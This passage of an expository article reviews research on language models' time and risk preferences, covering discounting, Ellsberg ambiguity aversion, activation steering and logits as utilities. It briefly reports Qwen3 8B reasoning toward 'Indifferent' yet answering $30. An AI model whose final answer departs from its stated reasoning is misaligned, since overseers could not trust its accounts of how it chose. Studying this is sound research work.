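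The measurement method can change the result as much as any of this. After the questionnaire, Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran a search in which they varied each item's later payment, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the amount at which the model changed its choice. Qwen3 4B changed its choice on 26 of the 27 items, and the median *k* at those points was 0.018. With the same instructions, the model was thus far more patient than people when measured by the questionnaire, but less patient than people when measured by the search.

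When asked to reason first, Qwen3 4B changed its choice on only 10 items, and it still took $31 today over $620 in a week. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe such refusals to wait as extreme present bias. But every item offers a choice between money now and money later, so the refusals are evidence only of impatience, or of the model repeating a stock phrase about "immediate access" regardless of the amounts. The lack of a switching point can also indicate patience. When Qwen3 8B had to answer as a heroin patient, it chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today and described this as practice in impulse control.

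In the older experiment, reasoning raised the share of questions on which GPT-4 chose the later payment from 16% to 34.5%. Its choices also varied with the language of the question. Without reasoning, it chose the later payment 29% of the time in Malay and 5% in Russian. Tak and colleagues also found that models responded irregularly to delays. A model's *k* is therefore valid only for the questions, amounts and answer format used to estimate it.

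### Deadlines

A second experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Most prompts also gave a time horizon, the date at which the outcome would count. With a horizon of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so it is the right choice whatever the chooser's discount rate.

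The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose correctly 95–100% of the time. Most of the small open-weight models were right less than half the time. With a two-year horizon, Qwen3 4B chose the money that would arrive eight years too late in 82% of cases. A newer version, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, did so in about half, because it nearly always took the option listed first. These models were ignoring the deadline, but they would look patient if judged only by how often they chose the larger sum.

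Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the Claude models got their perfect scores by following a crude rule, "under ten years, take the short-term option", rather than by reasoning about delivery. The evidence does not support this, because the larger sum arrives in exactly ten years, so the rule and correct reasoning lead to the same choices. Moving the delivery date to eight years would distinguish the two, since a model that reasoned about delivery would also move its cut-off.

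When the prompt gave no horizon, the smaller Claude models showed hardly any consistent preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the ten-year sum when it was listed second, but only 23% of the time when it was listed first. Claude Opus 4.7 chose it more than 90% of the time in either order. GPT-5.4 also favoured it in both orders. Of the four models examined in detail, GPT-5.4 responded most clearly to the size of the sum, choosing $100,000 in 63% of cases and $300,000 every time. An exponential chooser would wait ten years for the $100,000 only at a discount rate below about 17% a year, so the way a model's choices change with the size of the sum is evidence of how patient it is.

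### Locating and changing the preference

Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to find out where such a choice arises. One of their methods, activation patching, starts with two prompts that lead to different choices. They copy the internal activity of one component from the first run into the second and check whether the choice changes. All four methods they used pointed to the upper half of the network, and the attention component with the largest effect was in layer 24. The model represents time horizons there in order, from seconds to centuries. Between the end of the user's message and the start of the answer, this ordered information turns into a preference for either the short or the long option.

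They then added a "long-term" direction to the model's internal activity, much as Zhu and colleagues did with risk. At the best setting, the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one rose by a factor of about 3.4, but text quality fell at slightly higher strengths. The same layers also carry unrelated information, such as whether an earlier step in a chain of reasoning contained an error, so they are not dedicated to time preference.

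Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, measured the effect of a similar intervention in money. They used the larger Qwen3 32B with its written reasoning switched off. They computed the direction by subtracting the model's average internal activity on short-term answers from its average on long-term ones, using questions that were mostly about planning. Then they had the model advise a user choosing between one sum now and another after a delay of one hour to ten years.

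The study measured how large the later payment had to be, as a multiple of the immediate sum, before the model recommended waiting. Averaged over all the delays, this multiple was 2.67 without steering, 8.34 with strong short-term steering and 1.12 with strong long-term steering. The gap was widest at ten years. At that delay, the model with short-term steering advised taking the money now even when the later payment was 100 times as large, equivalent to growth of 58% a year. With long-term steering, it advised waiting for growth of about 6% a year. Steering with a random direction of the same size had much smaller and less consistent effects.

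The intervention changes impatience, since every question has an immediate option, but it may also change other things. Mráz and Shenk warn that the long-term answers used to derive their direction were more abstract and preventive than the short-term ones. In a travel-planning test, moderate long-term steering helped the model meet more of the common-sense requirements, while short-term steering and very strong long-term steering both made it do worse. A developer who used this direction to get more patient financial advice would therefore change more than the model's discount rate.

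Ordinary instructions are a simpler way to change a model's time preference, but many models respond to them poorly. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be either "future-oriented" or "present-oriented". They then gave the models a price list, a series of choices between 20 cents in four weeks and a payment in one week that fell from 20 cents to 13. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, changed their answers strongly in the instructed direction. GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented.

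Those two models also chose more patiently as a finance minister and less patiently in a national disaster. When asked how it had chosen, a DeepSeek model answered that it had modelled common human decisions. But the list is too coarse to measure much patience, because anyone with an exponential discount rate below about 0.0024 per day, or roughly 140% a year, switches at 19 cents. Models with discount rates of 5% and 100% a year would give identical answers. Because only a few cents are at stake and both payments are always at the same distance in time, the experiment tests whether a model can follow an instruction about time but cannot detect present bias.

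### An agent that has to keep waiting

In real life, people who choose a later reward usually have to keep choosing it while they wait. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat now or get two by waiting. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At each of about 20 steps, each representing a minute, an agent could eat the marshmallow for one point or wait. Agents that lasted until the end received two points.

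Across 19,200 runs, 76% of the agents waited to the end, 12.5% ate at the first step, and the rest gave in later. Agents gave in more often when they could see what others were doing. They also did so when they had to question themselves before each decision, although the researchers had expected the self-questioning to help. The assigned character had by far the largest effect. In any given minute, the odds of eating were 66 times higher for an agent playing a child than for one playing an adult. Without an assigned age or a craving for sweets, nearly every agent waited.

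No fixed exponential, hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic discount curve explains the agents that gave in late. The immediate reward stays at one point while the two-point reward gets closer, so waiting becomes more attractive every minute. An agent with any of these curves that waits at the first step will therefore wait to the end. The later failures must have another cause, such as the behaviour of other agents or the randomness of sampling. An agent with a 1% chance of printing the wrong answer at each step has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 20 steps. On a long task, this unreliability may matter more than any discount rate.

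The task could test present bias if, before the first step, the researchers asked each agent whether it would rather have one marshmallow at a set time tomorrow or two marshmallows 20 minutes after that. An agent that planned to wait and then ate at the first opportunity would have reversed its preference.

### Is hyperbolic discounting a mistake?

Ross and colleagues call steep discounting by models irrational, though they concede that nobody agrees on a rational rate. Interest rates provide a standard for money. At 5% a year, $60 in 30 days is worth $59.75 today, so an adviser should recommend it over $50 now unless the user needs cash or doubts the later payment will arrive. There is no comparable market rate for delaying a massage or a holiday.

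The case against hyperbolic discounting is that it makes people undermine their own plans. The saver in Laibson's model ends up with an outcome that matches neither their earlier plan nor their later one. People who foresee this will pay to restrict their future choices.

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, set out an argument on the other side, that the hyperbola can be a sensible response to an uncertain hazard. Suppose that a promised payment may fall through, with the same risk every day. If the daily risk λ is known, the promise survives for *t* days with probability *e*^(−λ*t*), and someone who maximises expected value discounts exponentially. If the risk is unknown, they have to average over the possible values. When these follow a gamma distribution (a common bell-like or falling curve over positive numbers) with mean *k* and shape *n*, the average is

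$$\left(1 + \frac{kt}{n}\right)^{-n}$$

For *n* = 1, this is exactly the hyperbolic curve. As *n* grows, the uncertainty shrinks and the curve becomes exponential.

A simpler case shows why this happens. Suppose a payer is equally likely to be completely reliable or to be unreliable, with a 2% chance each day that the promise lapses. A promise of $60 in 30 days is then worth about $46 on average, so $50 now is better. If both payments are pushed back a year, the $50 is worth about $25 and the $60 about $30, so the later payment is better. An unreliable payer would almost certainly have defaulted by then, so one who hasn't is almost certainly reliable, and waiting another 30 days adds almost no risk.

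This argument justifies both answers in a two-distance test, but it does not justify switching to the $50 after the year has passed. If the promise still holds then, the payer is almost certainly reliable, so a sensible chooser will still wait for the $60, while a present-biased chooser will take the $50. Researchers could distinguish the two kinds of chooser by telling a model that a year has passed and the promise has held, or by making it clear that both payments are certain.

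The hazard argument also has limits as a defence of models' choices. Qwen3 4B would have to estimate the chance of the later payment at below 5% to prefer $31 today to $620 in a week on these grounds. When the later sum was $85, the model wrote that both payments were guaranteed.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward, and its designer sets the discount rate. The designer chooses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward *j* steps away by γ^*j*. When γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and when γ is 0.999, it counts for 90%. This discounting is exponential, so the learner's objective contains no preference reversals. Tannira and Bettencourt note that designers mostly choose γ for computational convenience. A language model has no comparable setting for choices between amounts of money at different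 times, so researchers can only infer its discount rate from its answers.

The designer's choice of discount factor, γ, can determine whether a learner explores. Suppose one option always pays 0.8 points, and an untried option has a 30% chance of always paying 1 and otherwise always pays nothing. A learner with γ = 0.9 will try the unknown option once, because it values future rewards enough for the possible gain to outweigh the likely loss. A learner with γ = 0.5 will keep taking the 0.8 points and never find out what the other option pays.

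## Ambiguity aversion

The learner deciding whether to try a new option knew that it had a 30% chance of being good, but often nobody has such a figure. Someone lending to a new company, for example, may know what could happen without knowing how likely each outcome is. Ambiguity aversion is preferring known odds to unknown odds in a way that no single set of probabilities can explain. Avoiding unknown odds is not enough to establish it, because many sets of probabilities could explain that choice by making the unknown option worse.

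### Ellsberg's two urns

Ellsberg's three-colour urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each of four bets pays $100 if a ball drawn at random has a winning colour:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
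| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer I to II, and IV to III. Every bet has the same two possible payoffs, so its expected utility depends only on the probability of winning. The two preferences therefore imply

$$P(R) > P(B) \quad\text{and}\quad P(B) + P(Y) > P(R) + P(Y)$$

Subtracting *P(Y)* from both sides of the second inequality leaves *P(B)* > *P(R)*, so red would have to be both more and less likely than black.

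The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, one of Savage's postulates, under which a chooser ignores any event in which two options pay the same. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, and III and IV both pay $100 on yellow. Without the yellow column the two pairs are identical, so someone who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV.

A simpler version uses two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 black and 50 white balls, and the other holds an unknown mix of the two colours. Many people prefer to draw from the known urn both when black wins and when white wins, as if each colour had less than an even chance in the unknown urn. A 2015 review of 39 experiments, cited in *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017), found that the median share of ambiguity-averse participants was 59%.

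### Risk aversion, pessimism and suspicion

Risk aversion cannot produce Ellsberg's pattern. A very cautious person might pay only $10 for bet I, but if they thought black was as likely as red, they would also pay $10 for bet II.

Pessimistic beliefs can explain either preference but not both. Someone who guesses that the urn holds 20 black and 40 yellow balls will prefer I to II, because 30 balls win instead of 20, and III to IV, because 70 win instead of 60. An experiment that offers only the first pair cannot distinguish this person from an ambiguity-averse one.

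Suspicion of the experimenter is harder to exclude. If participants think the experimenter will fill the urn after hearing the bet, they will expect no black balls under bet II and no yellow ones under bet III. The usual choices then make sense, because participants expect the urn's contents to depend on the bet. Experimenters can guard against this by filling the urn in advance and letting participants pick the winning colour. A test of a language model has no physical urn, but the prompt can state that the contents were fixed before anyone chose a colour.

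### Rules that allow the usual choices

The best-known alternative to Savage's theory is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989. The chooser has a set *C* of probability distributions instead of just one, and values each bet *f* by its worst expected utility within the set:

$$V(f) = \min_{P \in C} \sum_s P(s)\,U(f(s))$$

Suppose the set contains every mix from 0 to 60 black balls, and that winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0. The worst case for bet II is an urn with no black balls, so its value is 0, compared with 1/3 for bet I. The worst case for bet III is an urn with no yellow balls, so its value is 1/3, compared with 2/3 for bet IV. The rule therefore gives the usual choices, bets I and IV. The choices stay the same if the chooser considers only mixes with 20 to 40 black balls, where the values of the four bets are 0.33, 0.22, 0.56 and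 0.67.

A more flexible version gives the worst case a weight of α and the best case a weight of 1 − α. When α is 1, this is the maxmin rule. When α is 1/2 in this urn, bets I and II have the same value, and so do bets III and IV, so the chooser is neutral towards ambiguity.

In the smooth model, the chooser assigns a probability to each possible composition of the urn. They calculate a bet's expected utility for each composition, apply a function with diminishing returns, such as a square root, and average the results. This penalises bets whose chances of winning depend heavily on the composition. For example, if the urn is equally likely to hold 0 or 60 black balls, then with the square root bet I scores 0.58 and bet II 0.41, while bet III scores 0.79 and bet IV 0.82. In the smooth model, unlike in maxmin, a bet's value depends on how likely the worst composition is.

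People's aversion seems to be mild on average. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided money among three assets, only one of which had known odds. The best-fitting α was typically just above 1/2. The weighted worst-and-best-case rule described 43% of the participants better, and a rule based on equal probabilities for the three assets described 45% of them better. As with loss aversion, a single human figure would be a poor benchmark for a model.

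### Language models and the known urn

Very few researchers have tested language models for ambiguity aversion. Bini and colleagues included an Ellsberg question among the six preference questions they put to twelve older models. Tak and colleagues ran a more extensive test on small and medium-sized open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. A typical prompt offered a choice between two urns of 50 balls each, listed in random order. The known urn held equal numbers of red and black balls, and the prompt did not state the mix in the unknown urn. Either urn paid $30 for a red ball and nothing for a black one.

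Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time, whatever the size of the prize. Tak and colleagues describe this as far stronger ambiguity aversion than people typically show. The conversational version of Olmo 3 7B seemed neutral because it mostly followed the order of the options. When the order is random, a model that always takes the first option will choose each urn about half the time, so an average of 50% can mean that the model ignored the urns.

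The near-total preference for the known urn does not establish ambiguity aversion either. Red wins in both urns and the prizes are equal, so a chooser who thinks red and black equally likely in the unknown urn is indifferent between them. Helzner (2026) points out in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* that every option that reaches the maximum is acceptable under expected utility theory. A model that always broke ties in favour of the known urn would therefore score 100% without violating Savage's postulates. This is a realistic possibility, because most of the models in Marks and Vollberg's experiment favoured the sure amount when expected values were equal. The procedure could also make a very slight preference for the known urn look the same as a strong one, because Tak and colleagues always took the most likely next token.

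Two changes would together improve the design: paying $31 instead of $30 on the unknown urn, and adding a second bet in which black wins. The extra dollar breaks the tie, but without the second bet, a risk-neutral chooser who puts the chance of red at 48% would still refuse the unknown urn, since 0.48 × $31 is less than the $15 expected from the known urn. The second bet deals with such pessimism, but if the prize stayed at $30, an indifferent chooser could still take the known urn both times. With both changes, refusing the unknown urn for red and again for black would require each colour to have a probability below one half, which is impossible because the two probabilities must add up to 1.

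*An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) reports a human experiment with a version of the test that needs only one question. The known urn holds 49 white and 51 red balls, and the unknown urn holds 100 balls, each green or yellow. Participants bet on white, green or yellow without staking any money, and receive $10 if the ball drawn from the relevant urn has that colour. Whatever someone believes about the unknown urn, at least one of green and yellow must have a 50% chance or better, so betting on white can never maximise expected utility. Researchers could also measure the strength of a model's aversion by reducing the number of white balls until the model stopped choosing white. A model that switched at 40 would be giving up about ten percentage points of winning chance to avoid the unknown urn.

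### Do the choices fit together?

The urn results would mean more if the same models had coherent preferences elsewhere. Tak and colleagues tested this with the axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility:

| Axiom | What it requires | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The chooser can compare any two options | Ask each question in both orders and look for the same choice |
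| Transitivity | Preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C | Ask about all three pairs |
| Continuity | Some mix of a better and a worse outcome is exactly as good as a middling one | Offer $20 or a lottery between $30 and $10, raise the chance of $30 in steps of 5 points, and look for a single switch |
| Independence | Mixing the same third lottery into both options does not change the preference | Compare choices before and after the mixing |

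Models that reasoned before answering complied more often than models that did not. Tak and colleagues conclude that using models that do not reason first in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded", and they base their main results on the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B.

However, the tests are fairly easy to pass. The prompt for the continuity and independence tests included an instruction to maximise monetary gain, so a high score partly reflects the ability to follow that instruction. In the published example for independence, one option has a 67% chance of paying $30, the other has a 67% chance of paying $20, and both otherwise pay $10. A chooser with strong human-style probability weighting would also take the first option. High scores on such questions are therefore weak evidence of whether a model would make Ellsberg's choices.

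Another reason for doubt is that a model's answer can look like an ordinary preference for more money even when its written reasoning supports a different answer. When Qwen3 8B had to choose between $20 and $30, it reasoned that it could not receive money and should therefore answer "Indifferent", but its final answer was the $30.

Other results from the same study were also mixed. In the coin-flip test of loss aversion, the fitted choices of several models without reasoning implied that a larger possible loss made a bet more attractive, which suggests that they had not understood the task. Qwen3 4B would sell small items such as a mug or an umbrella for $5.17 on average but pay $7.89 to buy them. Every model tested showed this reversal of the usual human pattern, and Tak and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may lead models to quote "fair" prices. Qwen3 8B correctly required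 more compensation for longer delays, but Qwen3 4B required less.

### Induced emotion

Tak and colleagues then tried to induce emotions such as fear, anger and sadness in the models. They either told a model to pretend that it felt an emotion or added a direction associated with that emotion to its internal activity, much as Zhu and colleagues did with risk.

In people, sadness reduces ambiguity aversion. Telling Qwen3 4B to act sad slightly increased its preference for the known urn, but adding the sadness direction reduced that preference, especially for larger prizes. Adding the direction also reduced the preference in the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B. Qwen3 8B responded erratically. If Qwen3 4B was indifferent between the urns, even a small influence could change its choice, so the size of the shift does not reliably measure its attitude to ambiguity.

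The effects on risk were larger. When told to act afraid, Qwen3 4B almost never gambled, even if the prompt described the fear as mild. When told to act angry, it sometimes gambled even though the sure amount was worth more. Adding the fear direction had a more gradual effect, lowering the exponent of the value function from about 0.95 to 0.8 as the dose increased. At very high doses, the model became less sensitive to expected value.

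In social tasks, many of the changes matched findings from research on people. Sadness and disgust made most models reject unfair offers more often, and sadness made the reasoning models give more money away. Anger made Qwen3 4B recommend harsher punishments, but it also made many models favour more welfare assistance, whereas it makes people favour less.

The written reasoning suggests that the two methods work differently. When told to act afraid while choosing between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, Qwen3 8B discussed what a frightened person would choose, then took the $100. With the fear direction added, it also took the $100, but its reasoning strayed from the question and kept returning to which option was "worse". The first answer could come from knowledge of how fear affects people, and the second from confusion.

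### Sensitivity to expected utility

Helzner's study also uses gambles on urns, but it measures how closely a model's choices follow expected utility rather than whether it dislikes ambiguity. If option *r* has an expected utility of η*ᵣ*, the model assumes that the probability of choosing it is

$$P(r) = \frac{e^{\alpha\eta_r}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha\eta_j}}$$

Here α measures sensitivity, not the weight on the worst case. When α is 0, choices are random, and as α rises they approach perfect maximisation. Suppose the worst prize has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. If two options differ by 0.02 in expected utility, the odds of choosing the better one are about 9 to 1 when α is 110 and nearly 3 to 1 when α is 52.

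Helzner tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old, on 30 urn gambles with prizes from $0 to $3 and varying degrees of ambiguity. The models first wrote an assessment of each gamble, then chose from menus of two to four gambles. Each model made about 300 choices at each of five temperatures. GPT-4o's α fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at 1.5. Some decline is unsurprising, because a higher temperature makes the choice of tokens more random. Claude's α varied between 53 and 85 without a clear trend, over a narrower temperature range. The same contrast appeared when the models chose which insurance claims to investigate. However, that task could have detected a temperature effect on Claude only if the effect roughly halved α, so the contrast may not be real.

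Even a high α would not show that a model is neutral towards ambiguity. The fitting procedure estimates the model's beliefs about each gamble, and it can give bad outcomes extra weight in every ambiguous one. A model that always avoided ambiguous urns could therefore appear to be a consistent maximiser with pessimistic beliefs. Any choices that these beliefs did not explain would lower α, making the model appear more random. Helzner states that the method cannot separate ambiguity attitudes from distorted beliefs and noise. Testing for ambiguity aversion would require a formula with a separate parameter for it, and bets on complementary colours so that the estimated beliefs constrain one another.

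### Is ambiguity aversion irrational?

*On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) recounts that the experts Ellsberg consulted disagreed. Paul Samuelson followed the sure-thing principle, Jacob Marschak cheerfully violated it, and Savage himself was among those dismayed to find that they wanted to violate it. Savage regarded his postulates as a guide for correcting one's preferences, and he had changed his own answer after making a similar mistake with known odds. People who keep their preferences after reflection can reply that the principle needs correcting instead. It is useful to know that exactly 60 balls win in the bet on black or yellow, but the principle drops yellow from the comparison and so discards that information.

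Pawitan and Lee show how ambiguity aversion could lead to a certain loss. Someone might value bet II at $30 and bet III at $65, slightly below the fair prices of $33 and $67. If a trader buys both bets on the same draw for $95, the trader collects $100 whatever the colour, because exactly one of the bets must win. But they argue that people normally treat the bets as separate decisions about separate draws, and that the aversion would probably disappear if someone pointed out the single draw. A maxmin chooser is also less exposed to this loss than the example suggests. Someone who sells bet II does worst if the urn has many black balls, so if the full range of mixes is possible, a maxmin chooser would demand at least $67 for it, however little they would pay to buy it.

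The decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who felt guilty about his own violations, raised a different objection in 1961. Imagine tossing a fair coin before the draw. Under one plan, heads gives you bet I and tails gives you bet IV. Under the other, heads gives you II and tails gives you III. Someone with the usual preferences likes the first plan better however the coin lands. But if *b* is the chance of drawing black, the plans' chances of winning are

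$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The plans are equally good whatever the urn contains. With two urns, tossing a coin to choose which colour to bet on likewise gives exactly a 50% chance of winning from the unknown urn. Defenders of maxmin can accept this arithmetic and reply that the coin is a hedge that removes the ambiguity, and that someone can value a hedged pair of bets more than either bet alone. They must then deny that someone who would prefer one plan after the toss, whichever way the coin lands, must also prefer it before the toss. The hedge is also unavailable when someone else has fixed the winning colour, as in Tak and colleagues' prompts.

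Kuzmics and colleagues built such a hedge into their experiment. Before betting, their 27 participants knew they would see two balls drawn from the green-and-yellow urn, each returned afterwards. They had to state in advance which colour they would back after each possible result. Whatever the urn contains, green then yellow is as likely as yellow then green. Someone who backs green after the first sequence and yellow after the second therefore wins half the time when the two balls differ in colour, while backing white wins only 49% of the time.

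Of the 27 participants, 18 chose a plan that does worse than another for every mix of the two colours. The classical models of ambiguity aversion, including maxmin and the smooth model, rule out such a choice. The most common of these plans, chosen by 13 people, was to bet on green after two greens, yellow after two yellows and white after a mixed result. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that the classical models probably do not explain Ellsberg's original results either. They point out that 15 of the 17 people who bet on white after both mixed results would also have chosen it without the extra draws.

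The sample is small, and some participants may have missed the hedge. But other experiments had similar results. Kuzmics and colleagues describe one by Jabarian and Lazarus in which people win if two balls, drawn with replacement from one urn, have the same colour. If a share *p* of the balls has one colour, the chance of winning is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below the 50% of an evenly mixed urn. Yet 55% chose the evenly mixed urn. According to *Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space* (2019), Mark Machina devised variants of Ellsberg's examples in 2009 that pose problems for the main alternatives to expected utility.

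These experiments weaken the case that people's choices reflect a considered attitude to unknown odds, and they suggest better tests for language models. If a language model backed white after both mixed results, that choice would fit none of the classical models. If it backed white in the one-question version but hedged when the extra draws made that possible, its choices would fit maxmin, and a tie-breaking habit could not explain them.

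## Whether a model's answers are stable enough to be a preference

If a model always picks the first option listed, its answers can look like an attitude to risk. Its choices show a preference only if it picks the same option when the options are reordered or relabelled, when the answer format changes, and when a third option worse than both is added. Ge and colleagues found that order alone affected conversational models' choices.

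The choices also have to form a ranking without cycles. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for each improvement. Starting with A, they pay to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and end up with A again and $3 less. Economists call this a money pump, and an AI agent with a budget could lose money this way.

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) tested GPT's consistency by giving it 25 spending decisions in each of several domains, at varying prices. If a chooser buys basket X when Y would have cost less, and later buys Y when X would have cost less, no single ranking explains both purchases. The consistency score is the fraction of every budget left after the smallest uniform cut that removes these conflicts, so 0.95 means a cut of 5% and 1 means no conflicts. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) summarises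 the findings by describing the choices as structured, less varied than people's and sensitive to framing.

### Logits as utilities

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, begin with a mathematical equivalence. In a random-utility model, a standard tool for analysing consumer choice, each option has a fixed utility. The chooser adds a random disturbance to each one and takes the highest total. For a language model, let the fixed utility of option *i* be its logit *z*, and scale the disturbance by the temperature *T*:

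$$U_i = z_i + T\varepsilon_i$$

If each ε is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), an option's chance of having the highest total exactly equals the probability that the software picks its token. With two options whose logits differ by 1, the higher one is therefore picked 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% at 0.5, as before. Lowering the temperature shrinks the noise without changing the utilities.

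Researchers can study an open-weight model's choices more directly than a person's, because they can read the logits and the software sets the amount of noise. With people, they have to infer utilities from choices while guessing at the noise.

The equivalence holds for any logits, so it does not show that a model has preferences. A program that always gave the letter A a logit of 5 and B a logit of 4 would fit the formula perfectly, whatever the letters stood for. Within one prompt, the logits also rank the options without cycles, as any list of numbers would. The test of a preference is whether the gap between two options' logits stays the same from one prompt to the next.

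### Six tests on twelve models

Buchanan and Foster tested this with investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. The model had to complete the phrase "I choose Option" with one letter, at temperature 1 and without writing out its reasoning. Each test produced a score from 0 to 1.

| Test | What it requires | Range across models |
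|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All the probability goes to the letters on offer | 0.76–1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get equal probability | 0.00–0.84 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and less risk is more likely to be chosen | 1.00 for all |
| Transitivity | Choices among three portfolios do not cycle | 0.86–1.00 |
| Continuity | As one portfolio gradually improves, the model passes through indifference | 1.00 for all |
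| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.12–0.92 |

The models did well on the tests of ranking. The lowest transitivity score was Claude Haiku 4.5's, and some of its apparent cycles may be sampling error, since the researchers estimated each of its choice probabilities from only 25 answers. The failures were in the treatment of identical and irrelevant options:

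| Model | Reflexivity | Irrelevant alternatives | Risk aversion (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
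| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.008 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

When both answer letters stood for the same portfolio, Llama 3.1 8B split its probability between them about 58 to 42, while Qwen3 14B put more than 99.9% on one letter. A score of 0.122 for irrelevant alternatives means adding a useless third portfolio typically changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15.

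These two scores partly measure how decisive a model is. Gemma 4's logits respond about 40 times as strongly to a difference in utility as Llama 3.1 8B's. Dividing all of Gemma's logits by 40 would raise both scores sharply without changing its rankings. When Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of one model to be increasingly decisive, the score for irrelevant alternatives fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50. Llama's high scores are therefore partly due to its weak preferences.

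The good scores on ranking also need a qualification, because the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged out the effect of position, while a user sees only one order. In Buchanan and Foster's appendix, position never decided the choice among the seven open-weight models when one portfolio was better on both measures. But when one portfolio offered a higher return for more risk, the models chose the same position in both orders, whichever portfolio was there, in 14% of pairs. When the portfolios were about equally attractive, they did so in 42%. These results contradict Buchanan and Foster's claim that position matters only when the portfolios are identical and so has no economic consequence.

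### How much risk aversion, and how firmly

To estimate attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assume that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ has utility

$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$$

with both measured in percent. A β of zero means that only the expected return counts, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. All twelve estimates were positive. Consider a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation against one with 5% and 10%. The first is worth 10 − 1,000β and the second 5 − 125β, so they are equal when β is about 0.0057. According to the estimates, Ministral, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o would lean towards the safer portfolio and the other eight models towards the riskier one.

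Small changes in wording can change how the models compare. Ministral had the highest β, 0.0114, but in two reworded prompts it fell to 0.0043, low enough that Ministral would take the riskier portfolio. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, close to risk neutrality, when the prompt used a compact list instead of sentences. That is a 60-fold change, while β varies less than fourfold across the twelve models. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050, so it is much more likely to reflect a real attitude to risk.

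The position effect grew when four small models explained their choice in writing before making it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage of being listed first rose from 0.17 logits to 2.6, enough to turn a 50–50 choice into a 93–7 one.

Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen attitude. For each training pair, they calculated the odds that a chooser with the target β would give, then adjusted the model's weights to bring its logit gap closer to those odds. On new pairs, targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045 produced estimates of 0.000087 and 0.00456. (The paper places both targets inside the 95% confidence intervals, but by its own standard errors they lie well outside. The misses are still too small to matter in practice.)

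Training the model to the target attitude was not enough to make its answers stable. An earlier version of the training also hit both targets, but the model scored only 0.36 and 0.59 on ignoring irrelevant alternatives. These scores rose to 0.95 and 0.80 after the researchers added separate penalties for responding to position and to useless options. The test pairs were the same kind of portfolio question as the training pairs, so the experiment does not show that the trained attitude would affect other decisions.

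### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.6

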